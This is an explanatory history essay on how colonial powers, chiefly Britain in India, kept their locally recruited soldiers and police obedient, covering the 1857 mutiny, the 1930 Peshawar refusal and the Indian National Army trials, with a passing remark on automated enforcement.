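# The loyalty of colonial armies and police at the end of empire, and what automated enforcement would change

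## Who enforced colonial rule, and what kept them obedient?

The European empires in Asia, Africa and the Middle East enforced their rule mainly through soldiers and policemen recruited from the colony itself or from another colony of the same empire. Under European command, these forces put down riots, guarded frontiers and fought overseas in the ruling country's wars. Metropolitan troops, meaning soldiers recruited in the ruling country, were too few and too expensive to do the work alone.

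The arrangement made empire affordable, but it also made the government depend on the loyalty of its soldiers and police. Doubts about that loyalty troubled British officials and generals before they left India in 1947, and recurred in other colonies over the next two decades. Historians still disagree about whether these doubts forced the colonial powers to leave, or only hastened a departure that was coming anyway and shaped its terms. A related question now arises about automated enforcement, since a ruler who could watch, police and fight with machines might not need such men at all.

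### How few Europeans there were

British India was the largest case. Hansard (1939), the official record of British parliamentary debates, gives the British Army's strength there on 1 July 1939 as 2,630 officers and 37,668 other ranks. India had more than 350 million people, so there was roughly one British soldier for every 9,000 inhabitants. Two years earlier, the garrison had about 15,000 more men.

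The Indian Army was a separate and much bigger force, with Indian soldiers and mostly British officers. Naval Historical Review (2017) puts it at 194,373 men in September 1939, nearly five for each British soldier in the country. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare gives 177,000 Indians and 43,000 British at about the same date, which is closer to four to one. *A Data Portrait*, a compilation from official histories, counts 4,424 officers in 1939, of whom 396 were Indian, so about 4,000 British officers commanded an army of nearly 200,000. British Military History's *India 1930* describes the army's main task as policing the Indian Empire.

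Colonial police forces were organised in a similar way. *Colonial policing* describes a "classic" model that recurred across the European empires, in which white officers commanded men who lived in barracks apart from the local community and worked more like soldiers than constables. Each force departed from the model in its ethnic make-up and training. *Law Enforcement in British Colonial Africa* (Deflem, 1994) compares the police of Nyasaland (now Malawi), the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Kenya, and relates their organisation to the general character of British rule. African soldiers and policemen in such forces were called askaris, especially in East Africa. The European administration above them was so small that the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene called it the "thin white line".

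### The rebellion of 1857 and the Peel Commission

The British learned as early as 1857 what could happen when colonial soldiers stopped obeying. Until 1858 the East India Company, a trading company turned government, ruled British India with three armies, those of Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Weapons and Warfare gives their strength in 1856 as about 238,000 Indians, alongside 45,000 British troops, a ratio of more than five to one. In May 1857 sepoys (Indian private soldiers) of the Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. Mutiny here means a collective refusal of military orders, with or without violence; the 1857 mutiny was very violent. *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) reports that within six weeks, 39 of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments had mutinied in whole or part, or been disbanded. The British had disarmed another 13.

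The familiar explanation for the 1857 mutiny is that sepoys refused to bite cartridges greased with cow fat, forbidden to Hindus, and pig fat, forbidden to Muslims. Two Indian historians who published on the centenary, S. N. Sen and R. C. Majumdar, both put the defence of religion first. David argues instead that the grievances were mostly professional (pay, promotion, bad relations with British officers) and that the ringleaders were looking for a better employer. Many rebel regiments did keep their ranks and command structure after they mutinied, and at Lucknow their officers made double pay a condition of accepting a new king. He also points out that the official inquiry afterwards never mentioned religion, but this is weaker evidence because nobody had asked the inquiry specifically for causes. The disagreement matters in practice because, if sepoys had mutinied over their terms of service,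 better terms might keep them loyal.

That inquiry was a Royal Commission under Major-General Jonathan Peel, the Secretary of State for War. It reported in March 1859, after the Crown had taken over India from the Company. It recommended keeping about 80,000 European troops in the country, 50,000 of them in Bengal and 15,000 each in Madras and Bombay. The cavalry and infantry should have at most two Indian soldiers to each European in Bengal, and at most three in the other two armies. Artillery should be mainly European, so that mutineers would have no guns. Some small exceptions survived. Hansard records Sir Charles Wood, then Secretary of State for India, assuring the Commons in 1865 that Indian gunners served only where the sun was too dangerous for white troops, and had charge of two or three guns at any one point. Commanders also grouped one European regiment with every two Indian ones,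 so that every major station had Europeans.

Sources differ on how closely the army kept to the ratio. David puts it at around one to two until 1914. Weapons and Warfare gives figures of 65,000 British and 205,000 Indians for 1863, which is about one to three. Either ratio is a large change from 1856.

In a debate on the commission's plan, recorded in Hansard, one speaker objected that 80,000 Europeans could not safely hold some 300,000 armed Indians in check. He said the rebellion had shown that even certain destruction would not stop a regiment "if it once had caught the infection".

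Troops from the north-western province of the Punjab had helped to put the rebellion down, and officials there worried about what the soldiers might conclude from that service. An official despatch in The London Gazette of June 1859 listed 58,815 men in the province's forces, including organised police. The Chief Commissioner thought it wise to keep Punjabis, as far as possible, from noticing that "the physical force in the country" was on their side. The despatch stressed that the men came from many groups with different religions, birthplaces and dialects.

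### Pay, pride and separation

A European garrison could punish a mutiny, but the army relied mainly on money to keep men from wanting one. Singh (2006) argues in *The Anatomy of Dissent in the Military of Colonial India* that pay and pension were the chief attraction for most recruits, who tended to come from poor districts with no other wage work. An official gazetteer of 1910 noted that most recruits from the Jat farming community in Rohtak, Punjab, came from villages without irrigation. Farm work on the canal lands paid reliably enough that few men left it.

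An infantry sepoy earned only seven rupees a month until 1895. David, using the historian David Omissi's figures, puts the cost of a month's food, firewood and tobacco at just under half of that in 1848 and about two-thirds in 1875. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, and the government eventually raised the basic rate to nine rupees in 1895 and eleven in 1911. From 1861 a commanding officer could discharge a man on his own authority, and a discharged man automatically lost his pension. A sepoy with long service could therefore lose a good deal by one act of disobedience. History Hit's *5 Facts about the Indian Contribution During World War Two* lists land, along with food, money and technical training, among the offers that drew recruits in that war.

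Officers tended to put more weight on pride in the regiment. Before 1857 an ambitious British officer in Bengal tried to leave his regiment for a better-paid staff or civil post, and David found a link between how long a commander had served with his men and how disaffected they were when the rebellion came. The reforms of the 1860s made regimental duty a well-paid job for selected officers. They also cut the number of British officers in an Indian regiment to six, besides the doctor, and gave command of companies to subedars, Indian officers who had mostly risen from the ranks. John Jacob, the cavalry commander whose ideas shaped much of this, thought too many British officers stifled an Indian soldier's "love for and pride in the service".

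Subedars still ranked below every British officer, however junior, and some officials objected to letting them command even a company. Sir William Denison, Governor of Madras, feared that Indian officers who led troops in action would become "a class of men more dangerous than useful".

The army also changed whom it recruited. Before 1857 the Bengal infantry had come largely from high-caste Hindus of Oudh and neighbouring provinces in the Ganges plain. By 1893 such men filled only nine of its 64 regiments. Recruiters had moved to the Punjab, Nepal and the North-West Frontier. The doctrine of "martial races", which developed to justify the move, held that only some peoples were natural soldiers, among them Sikhs, Gurkhas, Rajputs and north-western Muslims. Before 1914, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the army disbanded regiments from the south and replaced them with northerners.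 In the First World War, according to *A Data Portrait*, the Punjab supplied 40.7 per cent of all recruits.

The doctrine seems to have classified communities at least partly by how far the colonial state trusted them politically, and it is hard to take as a finding about who could fight. The men it excluded had filled the ranks of the Bengal Army for decades before they rebelled. Singh argues that the state kept changing its definition of "martial" and "criminal" communities in response to dissent among its soldiers.

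Officials argued for years over whether to mix these communities within a regiment or keep them apart. The Peel Commission wanted them mixed throughout. Wood wanted the regiments to differ from one another, so that if one mutinied the next would be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". From 1862 the Bengal Army used several systems at once. In a "general mixture" regiment, men of different communities served in the same companies. In a "class company" regiment, each company came from one community, and in a "class regiment" all the men came from the same one. Commanding officers of the mixed regiments later began to report that long service together was wearing away the differences between their men and giving them a common spirit. The government thought this increased the risk of a combined mutiny, and it abolished the general mixture in Bengal in 1883.

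Posting men far from home also helped keep them obedient. The commission had asked that every recruit enlist for "general service", which let the government police a district with men who had no family there and perhaps did not speak its language. The government also sent Indian soldiers to other territories, and before the Second World War about 10,000 of them were helping to garrison Egypt, Aden, Singapore, Kenya and Iraq.

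For a long time the system appeared to work. David cites a count of 20 mutinies in the Indian Army between 1858 and 1947, half of them during the two world wars and none before 1886. Most of the earlier ones were peaceful protests over pay, promotion and conditions, and Omissi compares them to strikes. Sepoys attacked their officers in only one of the 15 mutinies between the 1880s and the 1930s, at Singapore in 1915. David credits the reforms for this record. Singh would call the count too narrow because it leaves out grumbling, malingering and desertion. In his account, loyalty came in degrees, and small refusals prepared the way for larger ones.

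### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In his 1972 essay "Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism", the British historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory of empire on this dependence on local people. Earlier writers had mostly explained empire by what happened in Europe, but Robinson looked at the colonised societies. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, summarises his view that local people who worked with the colonial state helped to create empires, then to preserve them, and eventually to dissolve them.

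The argument is roughly that a European power could never send enough of its own people to govern a large conquered population, so it bargained with local people who had influence or wanted some. A chief or landlord got office, protection or trade, and in return delivered taxes, information and the compliance of people who would not have obeyed a foreigner. Rule was cheap as long as enough people found the bargain worth keeping. Nationalist politicians won by drawing these collaborators away, and the rulers had to leave once they could find no more.

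Later historians have kept much of this account. In *Ending empire and imagining the future*, Frederick Cooper argues that French and British rule in Africa broke apart at its "internal cracks" rather than falling to an all-out assault. His emphasis differs slightly from Robinson's. He attributes the damage to Africans whom the empires had selectively admitted to political life and who used that opening to demand more.

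Bührer and colleagues prefer "cooperation" to "collaboration" in most cases. "Collaboration" suggests treason, especially to French and German readers who think of the Nazi occupation, and it assumes a nation to betray where often none yet existed. They also object that Robinson wrote mainly about elites and high politics and said less about people further down, and that cooperation was seldom freely given. When it failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it with violence.

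That last point gives soldiers and police a special place in the theory. A government could send troops against a chief who stopped cooperating, but if troops stopped cooperating, it could send only other troops. The Peel ratio and Wood's mutually alien regiments were meant to cover this case. Robinson's account of how empires end can also become circular. If the end of an empire is itself taken as proof that collaborators had run out, no case could count against him. Testing the theory requires separate evidence of what soldiers, policemen and officials were still willing to do.

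### What the Second World War did to the safeguards

The European garrison in India had begun to shrink before the Second World War. Hansard (1930) records that the Secretary of State for India put the ratio of British to Indian troops at 1 to 2.4. He warned that this figure covered the whole army, including technical branches, and could not be compared with the 1859 figures for cavalry and infantry. By 1939, after the cuts of the previous two years, the ratio was between 1 to 4 and 1 to 5. The counts do not cover exactly the same men, but India was moving back towards the ratio of 1856. In June 1940, after the fall of France, eight regular British regiments went home and less experienced part-time units took their place.

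By the end of the Second World War, the Indian Army had grown more than tenfold, to 2,065,554 men, according to Naval Historical Review. The "martial" communities it preferred could not supply so many. The National Archives' *Indian army recruitment 1939-1944* puts the Punjab's share of enrolments into the defence services at 25.5 per cent between September 1939 and the end of 1944. The Punjab was still the largest source, but its share was well below that of the previous war. Madras, whose regiments the army had once disbanded as unmartial, supplied 18.4 per cent. Hunger led some men to enlist. Recruiters relaxed the medical rules and took underweight men, and troops from the north-west gained between five and ten pounds within four months on the basic army ration. The army still tended to keep the "martial" groups in the fighting regiments.

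The officers were a harder problem. Indianisation, the replacement of British officers with Indians, had moved very slowly. Indians got ten cadet places at Sandhurst, the British officer academy, in 1917, and in 1931 the army still confined Indian officers with full commissions to one segregated division. When the Second World War began, the commander-in-chief, General Robert Cassels, wanted to fix a high ratio of British to Indian officers. According to an account on Scroll.in, he warned that faster Indianisation would ruin the army as an instrument of war. By 1941 the policy had left units desperately short of officers. His successor, General Claude Auchinleck, reversed it, and the number of Indian officers rose sharply from January 1942.

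*A Data Portrait* counts 8,340 Indians among 42,930 officers in September 1945. Their share had risen from 9 to 19 per cent, but none held a rank above brigadier. The same figures imply that the number of British officers grew more than eightfold, nearly keeping pace with the army. The officers' experience did not keep pace, because a wartime commission could not supply the long acquaintance between a commander and his men that the reformers of the 1860s had tried hard to restore.

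Service abroad separated Indian soldiers from nationalist politics at home, but it also exposed them to foreign agents, to comparison with better-paid white troops and, in Malaya, to capture. By early 1942 some 264,000 Indian troops were overseas, including 91,000 in Iraq and 50,000 in Malaya. Willett (2025), in *Cawthorn, Auchinleck and British Countermeasures against the Indian National Army*, notes four mutinies between 1939 and 1941, in Egypt, Malaya, Hong Kong and Bombay. British investigators suspected links to a wider plot by Sikh revolutionaries. Japan then captured thousands of Indian soldiers in its victories in Asia, and some of these prisoners formed the Indian National Army, which fought beside Japan against the British.

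The troops in India kept obeying orders. In August 1942, the arrest of the leaders of the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, set off the most serious rising since 1857, and Indian soldiers fired on Indian crowds when ordered to. That year, according to Willett, the army acknowledged that most of its new Indian officers were likely to be nationalists.

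## Why can doubt about soldiers bind a ruler before any of them mutiny?

Indian soldiers obeyed in August 1942, but that did not guarantee they would obey the next time. A government decides whether to attempt something, such as arresting a popular leader or holding a city through a general strike, by estimating how its soldiers and police will behave. If it thinks they are unlikely to obey, or is just very unsure, it may decide against the attempt. The army's record then stays good because no soldier was given the order he might have refused.

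### From shirking to defection

Loyalty usually fails by degrees, and the mildest failure is half-hearted obedience. A policeman walks his beat and notices nothing, or a soldier aims over people's heads. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, call this shirking. Commanders find it hard to detect because shirking can look much like caution.

A policeman who resigns does so openly and removes only himself from the force, at least until others copy him. In a strike, men stop work together over pay or conditions and generally intend to return once the dispute is settled. Soldiers who do the same are committing mutiny, even if they call it a strike.

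Mutinies can be peaceful. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* classes a little over a third of them as violent and links 6 per cent to civilian deaths. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, points out that mutineers normally stay in the army and make demands of their superiors, often as publicly as they can. Defectors leave and join the other side. A government can sometimes end a mutiny by raising pay or removing an unpopular officer, but it has much less to offer men who are already fighting for its opponents.

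### How much force can a ruler count on?

Man for man, defection also costs a ruler twice as much as refusal. If 1,000 soldiers sit in their barracks, he has 1,000 fewer to use. If they join the rebels, he has 1,000 fewer and also faces 1,000 more, so he needs another 1,000 loyal men just to offset them. A simple formula captures this:

Usable force = M + (r − d)L

M is the number of metropolitan troops and L is the number in the locally recruited forces. A share r of L obeys and a share d defects. The rest have resigned, gone on strike or refused orders, and count for neither side.

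As an illustration, take M as 40,000 and L as 200,000, which is close to the sizes of the two armies in India in 1939, and suppose the ruler needs 150,000 men to keep control (an invented number). The metropolitan troops supply 40,000, so the local forces must supply the other 110,000, which is 55 per cent of their strength. This means r − d must be at least 0.55.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the local forces obey and 5 per cent defect. Then r − d is 0.75 and the usable force is 190,000, which is 40,000 more than the ruler needs. Now suppose that 60 per cent obey and 10 per cent defect. The usable force falls to 140,000, which is 10,000 too few, even though most of the local soldiers still obey. If the 10 per cent had stayed in barracks instead of defecting, the ruler would have had 160,000 and kept control.

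A larger M makes the ruler less dependent on the other troops. With 80,000 metropolitan troops, r − d would need to be only 0.35. The British enlarged the European garrison after 1857 for roughly this reason. A ruler who could replace L with machines would hope to drop r and d from the calculation.

A ruler never knows r or d in advance. Say he thinks there is a four in five chance that r − d is 0.75 and a one in five chance that it is 0.40. The average is 0.68, well above what he needs, but he still has a one in five chance of having only 120,000 men when he needs 150,000. If he won't run a 20 per cent risk of losing the country, he has to act as though the army were unreliable, even though it has not refused any orders. He can send for more metropolitan troops, if any are available, or concede enough to his opponents that he can manage with fewer than 150,000 men.

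The formula is crude. It counts every man equally, though a few gunners who defect with their guns might matter more than a battalion of recruits. It uses a single r for all orders, though the same man may fight willingly on a frontier and refuse to fire on a crowd in a city. It also leaves out the loyal troops needed to guard the doubtful ones, and the people who may come into the streets once they see soldiers hesitate.

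### Granovetter's crowd of 100

A bigger difficulty is that soldiers' decisions to refuse orders depend on one another. A soldier who refuses alone faces a court martial, but the army can hardly imprison a whole battalion, so each man has a reason to watch what the others do first.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example and listing strikes among the other applications. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin, in that person's view, to outweigh the drawbacks.

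Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. Now nobody follows the first rioter, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so an almost identical crowd produces one rioter instead of 100.

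In general, let p be the share of the crowd that has joined the riot so far, and let F(p) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than p. At the next step, a share F(p) will have joined, so the riot stops growing when F(p) = p.

The result also holds without the artificial spacing of the thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the average threshold at 25 and varying the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just above that point, the number jumped to nearly 100.

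Reports on morale tend to describe a unit's average mood, but if the model is right, a commander would need to know the whole distribution of thresholds, including whether any man would mutiny once one other had. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spaced thresholds, about half will have no rioters or only one, and Granovetter concluded that two cities with the same distribution of thresholds could have quite different histories of rioting. Two companies of infantry from the same villages could presumably differ in the same way.

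Soldiers also know one another, unlike most people in a crowd. Granovetter gave the example of a man who will join a riot once 50 per cent of the crowd is rioting. If he sees 48 people out of 100 rioting, he would normally hold back. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those 20 have joined, and he gives a friend twice the weight of a stranger, his weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. In simulations of the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, though, ties between friends usually broke the chain reaction, and the most common result was a single rioter.

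Later work has softened the conclusion. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) objected that people don't know their own thresholds exactly. In their simulations, each person became more likely to join as the crowd approached his threshold, so he might mistakenly act early or hang back. With an average error rate of only about 3 per cent, much of the unpredictability disappeared, probably because someone would act early where the cascade would otherwise have stopped. The same randomness sometimes started a cascade in a group with no natural instigator, and both effects grew stronger in larger groups. If an army behaves like this, removing the known agitators may not make it safe. Neither model has been properly tested on mutinies, and they are best taken as reasons to distrust confident predictions in either direction.

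### The Garhwal Rifles at Peshawar, April 1930

In the spring of 1930 Gandhi was leading a campaign of civil disobedience across India. On 23 April the police in Peshawar, the chief city of the mostly Muslim North-West Frontier Province, arrested local leaders who supported or sympathised with the campaign, and a crowd besieged the police station where they were held. The troops on call included the 2nd Battalion of the 18th Royal Garhwal Rifles, who were Hindus from the Himalayan foothills. They had no family in the city and did not share the crowd's religion, so by the army's usual reasoning they were a safe choice.

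*The Peshawar Mutiny* (2015), which draws largely on the regiment's own history, describes what happened next. For days, officers had told the men not to fire without a direct order from a British officer or written authority from a magistrate, unless their lives were in danger. The crowd killed a British despatch rider, and an armoured car opened fire. One company of Garhwalis then stood in front of the crowd for more than an hour under attack with bricks, bottles and iron-tipped poles. A brick knocked their captain unconscious. When the crowd broke their line and tore away a rifle, the men fired three or four rounds, and their platoon commander shot two people dead with his revolver.

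The refusal came the next day, when the battalion was ordered to board lorries at about 4 p.m. for a 24-hour tour of duty in the city. Two platoons of a few dozen men each, half of one company, would not get in, and some of the men asked for their discharge. The rest of the battalion had already boarded but got out again to find shade, because the lorries were extremely hot. Their officers took this for a second refusal. The officers had also heard that the men had been slow to act the day before, and they concluded that the whole battalion was disaffected. The district commander disarmed it and sent it to Abbottabad, a quieter garrison town.

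In a statement printed in the Evening Post's *Troops Disaffected* (1930), the India Office in London admitted only that the conduct of two platoons had been "unsatisfactory". A court martial in June convicted 17 men, all non-commissioned officers. According to UK Parliament records, Havildar (sergeant) Chander Sing got transportation for life, meaning removal to a penal settlement. Another havildar got 15 years, two corporals got ten each, and the other 13 men got three to eight years' hard imprisonment. The army dismissed the ordinary riflemen. By the end of 1932 it had released eight of the 17.

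In the version now popular in India, the men refused to shoot unarmed demonstrators. According to eUttarakhand, a website on the region they came from, Chander Sing countermanded a British captain's order to fire on 23 April. The Friday Times' *Memories of the 1930 massacre in Peshawar* likewise reports that the 17 went to prison for failing to shoot, although it also records the refusal to patrol on the 24th. In the regiment's much less heroic version, a subedar had lost six months' increment of pay that day for mishandling rations, and he later confessed to organising the refusal out of resentment.

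The army's court of enquiry found that nobody had ordered the company to retaliate on the 23rd, and the men did fire in the end, so the story of the countermanded order looks doubtful. But the subedar's grudge doesn't explain everything either, since he commanded only one of the two platoons. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *Troops Disobey Orders* (1930), several men said at the court martial that they were fed up with Peshawar and unwilling to kill children and old people in the city. Others complained about pay, pensions or rations. The army had an interest in treating the affair as a quarrel over pay, and nationalists in treating it as a political stand.

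It was probably some of both, and the threshold model allows for that. Granovetter noted that two people with the same threshold need not share politics. A subedar with a private grievance could have refused first, and men with different reasons could have followed. It is still odd that the two platoons that suffered most from the crowd on the 23rd were not the two that refused on the 24th.

In the formula, d was zero at Peshawar, since no soldier joined the crowd. The government lost the use of the two platoons that refused, and also of the rest of the battalion, which had been willing to go but which it no longer trusted. The authorities brought in Gurkhas instead and took ten days to get the city fully under control. Unrest spread to other frontier towns, tribesmen raided across the border, and the government declared martial law in August. *The Peshawar Mutiny* treats these as consequences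 of the incident, but the city had risen before any soldier refused, and some of this would surely have happened anyway.

The military authorities pressed for Gandhi's arrest rather than concessions, arguing that the refusal could spread through the army if his movement went on. The government of Bombay also wanted him in prison, because it expected him to organise raids on salt depots, and the police arrested him on 5 May. Doubt about soldiers can therefore lead a government to repress sooner, while it still trusts enough of them. The army soon trusted this battalion again. On 17 May the commander-in-chief returned it to normal duty, without the two platoons, and it later served in operations against the Mahsuds, a people of the frontier.

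### What happens to governments whose forces stop obeying?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compiled 323 campaigns from many countries between 1900 and 2006, mostly attempts to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They classed each one as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. They also recorded whether the security forces had "defected", meaning a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders. This definition is much broader than changing sides and would include many mutinies.

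Among the nonviolent campaigns, they reported that such a breakdown made success 46 times more likely. This figure multiplies the odds of success against failure, so a campaign that began with one chance of success to three of failure would see its chance of success rise from 25 per cent to about 94 per cent, leaving partial successes aside. The estimate rests on 94 campaigns and is probably very imprecise. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, an E-International Relations review of the two researchers' later book, gives the book's smaller estimate that defections raised the probability of success by 60 per cent.

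Stephan and Chenoweth found that such breakdowns in loyalty had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns. They occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so they were not necessary for success there either.

Researchers are less sure what kind of opposition makes soldiers stop obeying. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to do so more often, but their test found no significant difference. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence since then "limited and mixed" and argue that researchers have lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. When they separated these, they found that shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support were more common in nonviolent campaigns, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent ones. If this holds for colonies,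 a peaceful movement mainly lowers r, while an armed rising is more likely to raise d as well. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset on the subject, but it starts when most colonies were already independent.

The way a ruler organises his forces may also affect their loyalty. Many rulers who fear a coup split the army into rival units that can check one another. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect where the ruler had taken many such precautions, which may help to explain why some regimes look stable until they suddenly collapse. Dworschak argues that the damage comes from the distrust behind the precautions, which tends to mean worse training and more frustration. He finds that defection becomes less likely where a government divides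 its forces so that each can specialise. The British kept Indian regiments apart more to check them than to let them specialise, though they feared mutiny more than a coup. There were few mutinies in India after 1858, so there is little sign that the policy backfired.

The most serious problem with all these results is that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Soldiers may bring a government down by refusing to obey it, but they may also refuse because they see it is already losing. Dworschak calls this bandwagoning, since few soldiers want to be on the losing side when the fighting stops. He cites East Germany in 1989, where large-scale defections followed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to intervene. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only in its peak year, so they could not tell whether soldiers defected before or after the government began to lose,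 and they acknowledged that their design could not establish causes.

Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom?*, studied 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006 and found that defections became less likely the longer a nonviolent campaign went on. Governments may learn to prevent defections. The pattern could also arise because campaigns that win over soldiers early tend to end early.

Bandwagoning is a particular worry in the colonial cases. Most sepoys had joined for pay and a pension, and those who expected the British to leave had to think about who would pay them afterwards. That expectation could make the army less obedient, which could in turn make the British leave sooner. A mutiny is therefore better evidence that soldiers forced a government's decision to leave if it broke out before the government had made that decision.

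## Why did the Indian National Army trials alarm British commanders?

In November 1945 the British put three Indian officers on trial in Delhi for defecting to the Japanese side. The officers had served in the Indian National Army (INA), which had been defeated and no longer existed. The trial still worried British commanders because it revealed how many Indian officers in the regular army sympathised with the accused. Nobody at headquarters could predict what those officers would do if the government carried out a severe sentence.

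### How prisoners of war became an army

Singapore surrendered to Japan on 15 February 1942. *Farrer Park* (Fay, 1994) describes how, two days later, British orders sent the British officers to Changi and the Indian soldiers to a sports ground called Farrer Park, where about 40,000 men gathered. A British colonel spoke briefly, handed some papers to Major Fujiwara Iwaichi, a Japanese intelligence officer, then saluted and left. Fujiwara told the Indians he was placing them under Mohan Singh, a Sikh captain the Japanese had picked up in northern Malaya. Mohan Singh, who was already recruiting, asked them to join an army that would free India. Captain Shah Nawaz Khan, later one of the defendants, remembered "being handed over like cattle".

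According to Ghosh's *The Indian National Army*, 40,000 of the 55,000 Indian prisoners had pledged to join the INA by the end of August 1942. Japan agreed to arm only 16,000 of them. Willett calls this the Indian Army's largest mutiny since 1857, though strictly it was a defection. The 40,000 were only about 2 per cent of the two million men the Indian Army had by the end of the war, but nearly three-quarters of those who had faced the choice. British commanders could find either figure reassuring or frightening, depending on how far they attributed the pledges to captivity.

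Mohan Singh soon fell out with the Japanese, who arrested him in December 1942, and the force almost collapsed. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of the Indian National Congress, revived it the next year. He had fled to Germany in 1941 to look for help against Britain. He recruited Indian civilians from South-East Asia to serve alongside the former prisoners. The Indian Army's commander-in-chief, General Claude Auchinleck, later put the INA's strength in 1945 at 45,000. By then only about a third were former prisoners.

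Ghosh relied heavily on court-martial evidence to compare the officers' motives by type of commission. None of the half-dozen or so captured officers who had trained at Sandhurst supported the INA wholeheartedly. Officers from the Indian Military Academy at Dehra Dun had mixed less with the British and complained much more. An Indian lieutenant earned 350 rupees a month, while a British one earned nearly double, and several officers had faced a colour bar in clubs and on trains in Malaya. Lieutenant Gurbaksh Singh Dhillon, another future defendant, had risen from the ranks. Fay records that the swimming club at Lahore refused to admit him even after he became an officer.

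Nearly all the officers distrusted the Japanese, and Ghosh thinks this fear motivated most of them more than the hope of liberating India did. Some joined the INA to protect their men and the Indian civilians in Malaya. Captain Prem Sahgal, the third defendant, said he joined because the British looked unable to keep Japan out of India. Shah Nawaz at first belonged to a group of about 60 officers who tried to hold the INA back from inside, but he changed his mind after hearing Bose speak.

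These men were explaining themselves to a court or to their own lawyers, so they had good reason to play down self-interest. Only two witnesses, both junior officers, were said to have joined to escape hard labour for the Japanese. Historians know less about the ordinary soldiers. Christopher Bayly and Tim Harper call them "rice soldiers", implying that they joined to eat. Singh objects that this makes them passive followers of their officers. A hungry prisoner could also be a nationalist, and historians cannot reliably tell from the surviving testimony how much each motive mattered.

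The INA fought beside the Japanese in an offensive on the India-Burma border in 1944. The offensive had failed by the middle of the year, and the INA broke up in early 1945 as Japan lost Burma. Willett judges that the INA had a negligible direct effect on the war, both in battle and in espionage. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the army that retook Burma, described one INA surrender as the biggest contribution the INA made to either side.

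### The JOSH campaign and the news blackout

Military intelligence in India took the INA far more seriously than Slim did. Its director, Major General W. J. Cawthorn, had helped investigate the mutinies of 1939–41, and Willett thinks those inquiries left the British unusually worried about subversion. Cawthorn knew little about the INA until October 1942, when a senior member of its espionage wing led a party into India and gave himself up. Within weeks, headquarters had told front-line troops to use passwords at night, set up centres to question men who claimed to have escaped from the Japanese, and commissioned a paper on the reliability of Sikhs.

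Cawthorn doubted whether the newer Indian officers would fight an enemy force that contained their relatives and old comrades. In April 1943 he circulated a letter from an unnamed Indian officer, who guessed that 60 per cent of his fellow Indian officers were strongly nationalist and the other 40 per cent were dissatisfied with Britain. Headquarters had little better evidence of the officers' views.

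The following month the army started a propaganda campaign called JOSH, an Urdu word for spirit or enthusiasm. It relied mainly on Indian captains and majors who spoke the men's languages. Information rooms displayed war news in maps and pictures, and weekly talking points depicted Japan as a rat nibbling at India. The training courses also covered low pay, late post and poor leadership, which the army reasonably believed made men more willing to listen to the enemy. Officers were to use the INA's name only with contempt. The usual term was "JIF", from "Japanese Indian Fifth Column".

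By 1945 the campaign's news-sheets claimed that sepoys despised JIFs and thought it their duty to shoot them. Willett believes JOSH did a lot to prepare the troops for the fighting of 1944–45, when Indians made up 70 per cent of Slim's army. JOSH probably helped, but much of the evidence comes from the people who ran it, and the army was improving its training at the same time. Some of the hostility was certainly real, as one officer remembered his men almost murdering an INA officer who had surrendered and begun to make excuses.

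Indian civilians heard almost nothing about the INA because the government kept it out of the newspapers. In August 1944 Cawthorn circulated a memo defending the blackout. He saw no middle course between silence and full publicity. He argued that publicity risked "a sensation throughout the country" and that it was too early to assume Bose was finished.

A week later Brigadier Ivor Jehu, of the public relations department, argued for releasing the story in a controlled way. He reasoned that while the INA was still fighting for Japan, any newspaper that praised it would be helping the enemy. He thought censorship could not last in peacetime, when "the political pot" would boil again and exaggerated tales of the INA's exploits would win it sympathy.

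Cawthorn won the argument and the blackout continued. Jehu's warning proved correct, although anti-British feeling was already strong in 1944 and an earlier release might also have gone badly. As a result, soldiers had spent two years hearing that INA men were traitors, but most of the soldiers' families first heard of these men in late 1945, as patriots on trial for their lives.

### The first Red Fort trial

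The court martial opened on 5 November 1945 in Delhi's Red Fort, once the palace of the Mughal emperors. The British had banished the last emperor after the rebellion of 1857, and Open's *The 'INA Three' Trial the Raj Lost* compares his banishment to the defendants' sentence.

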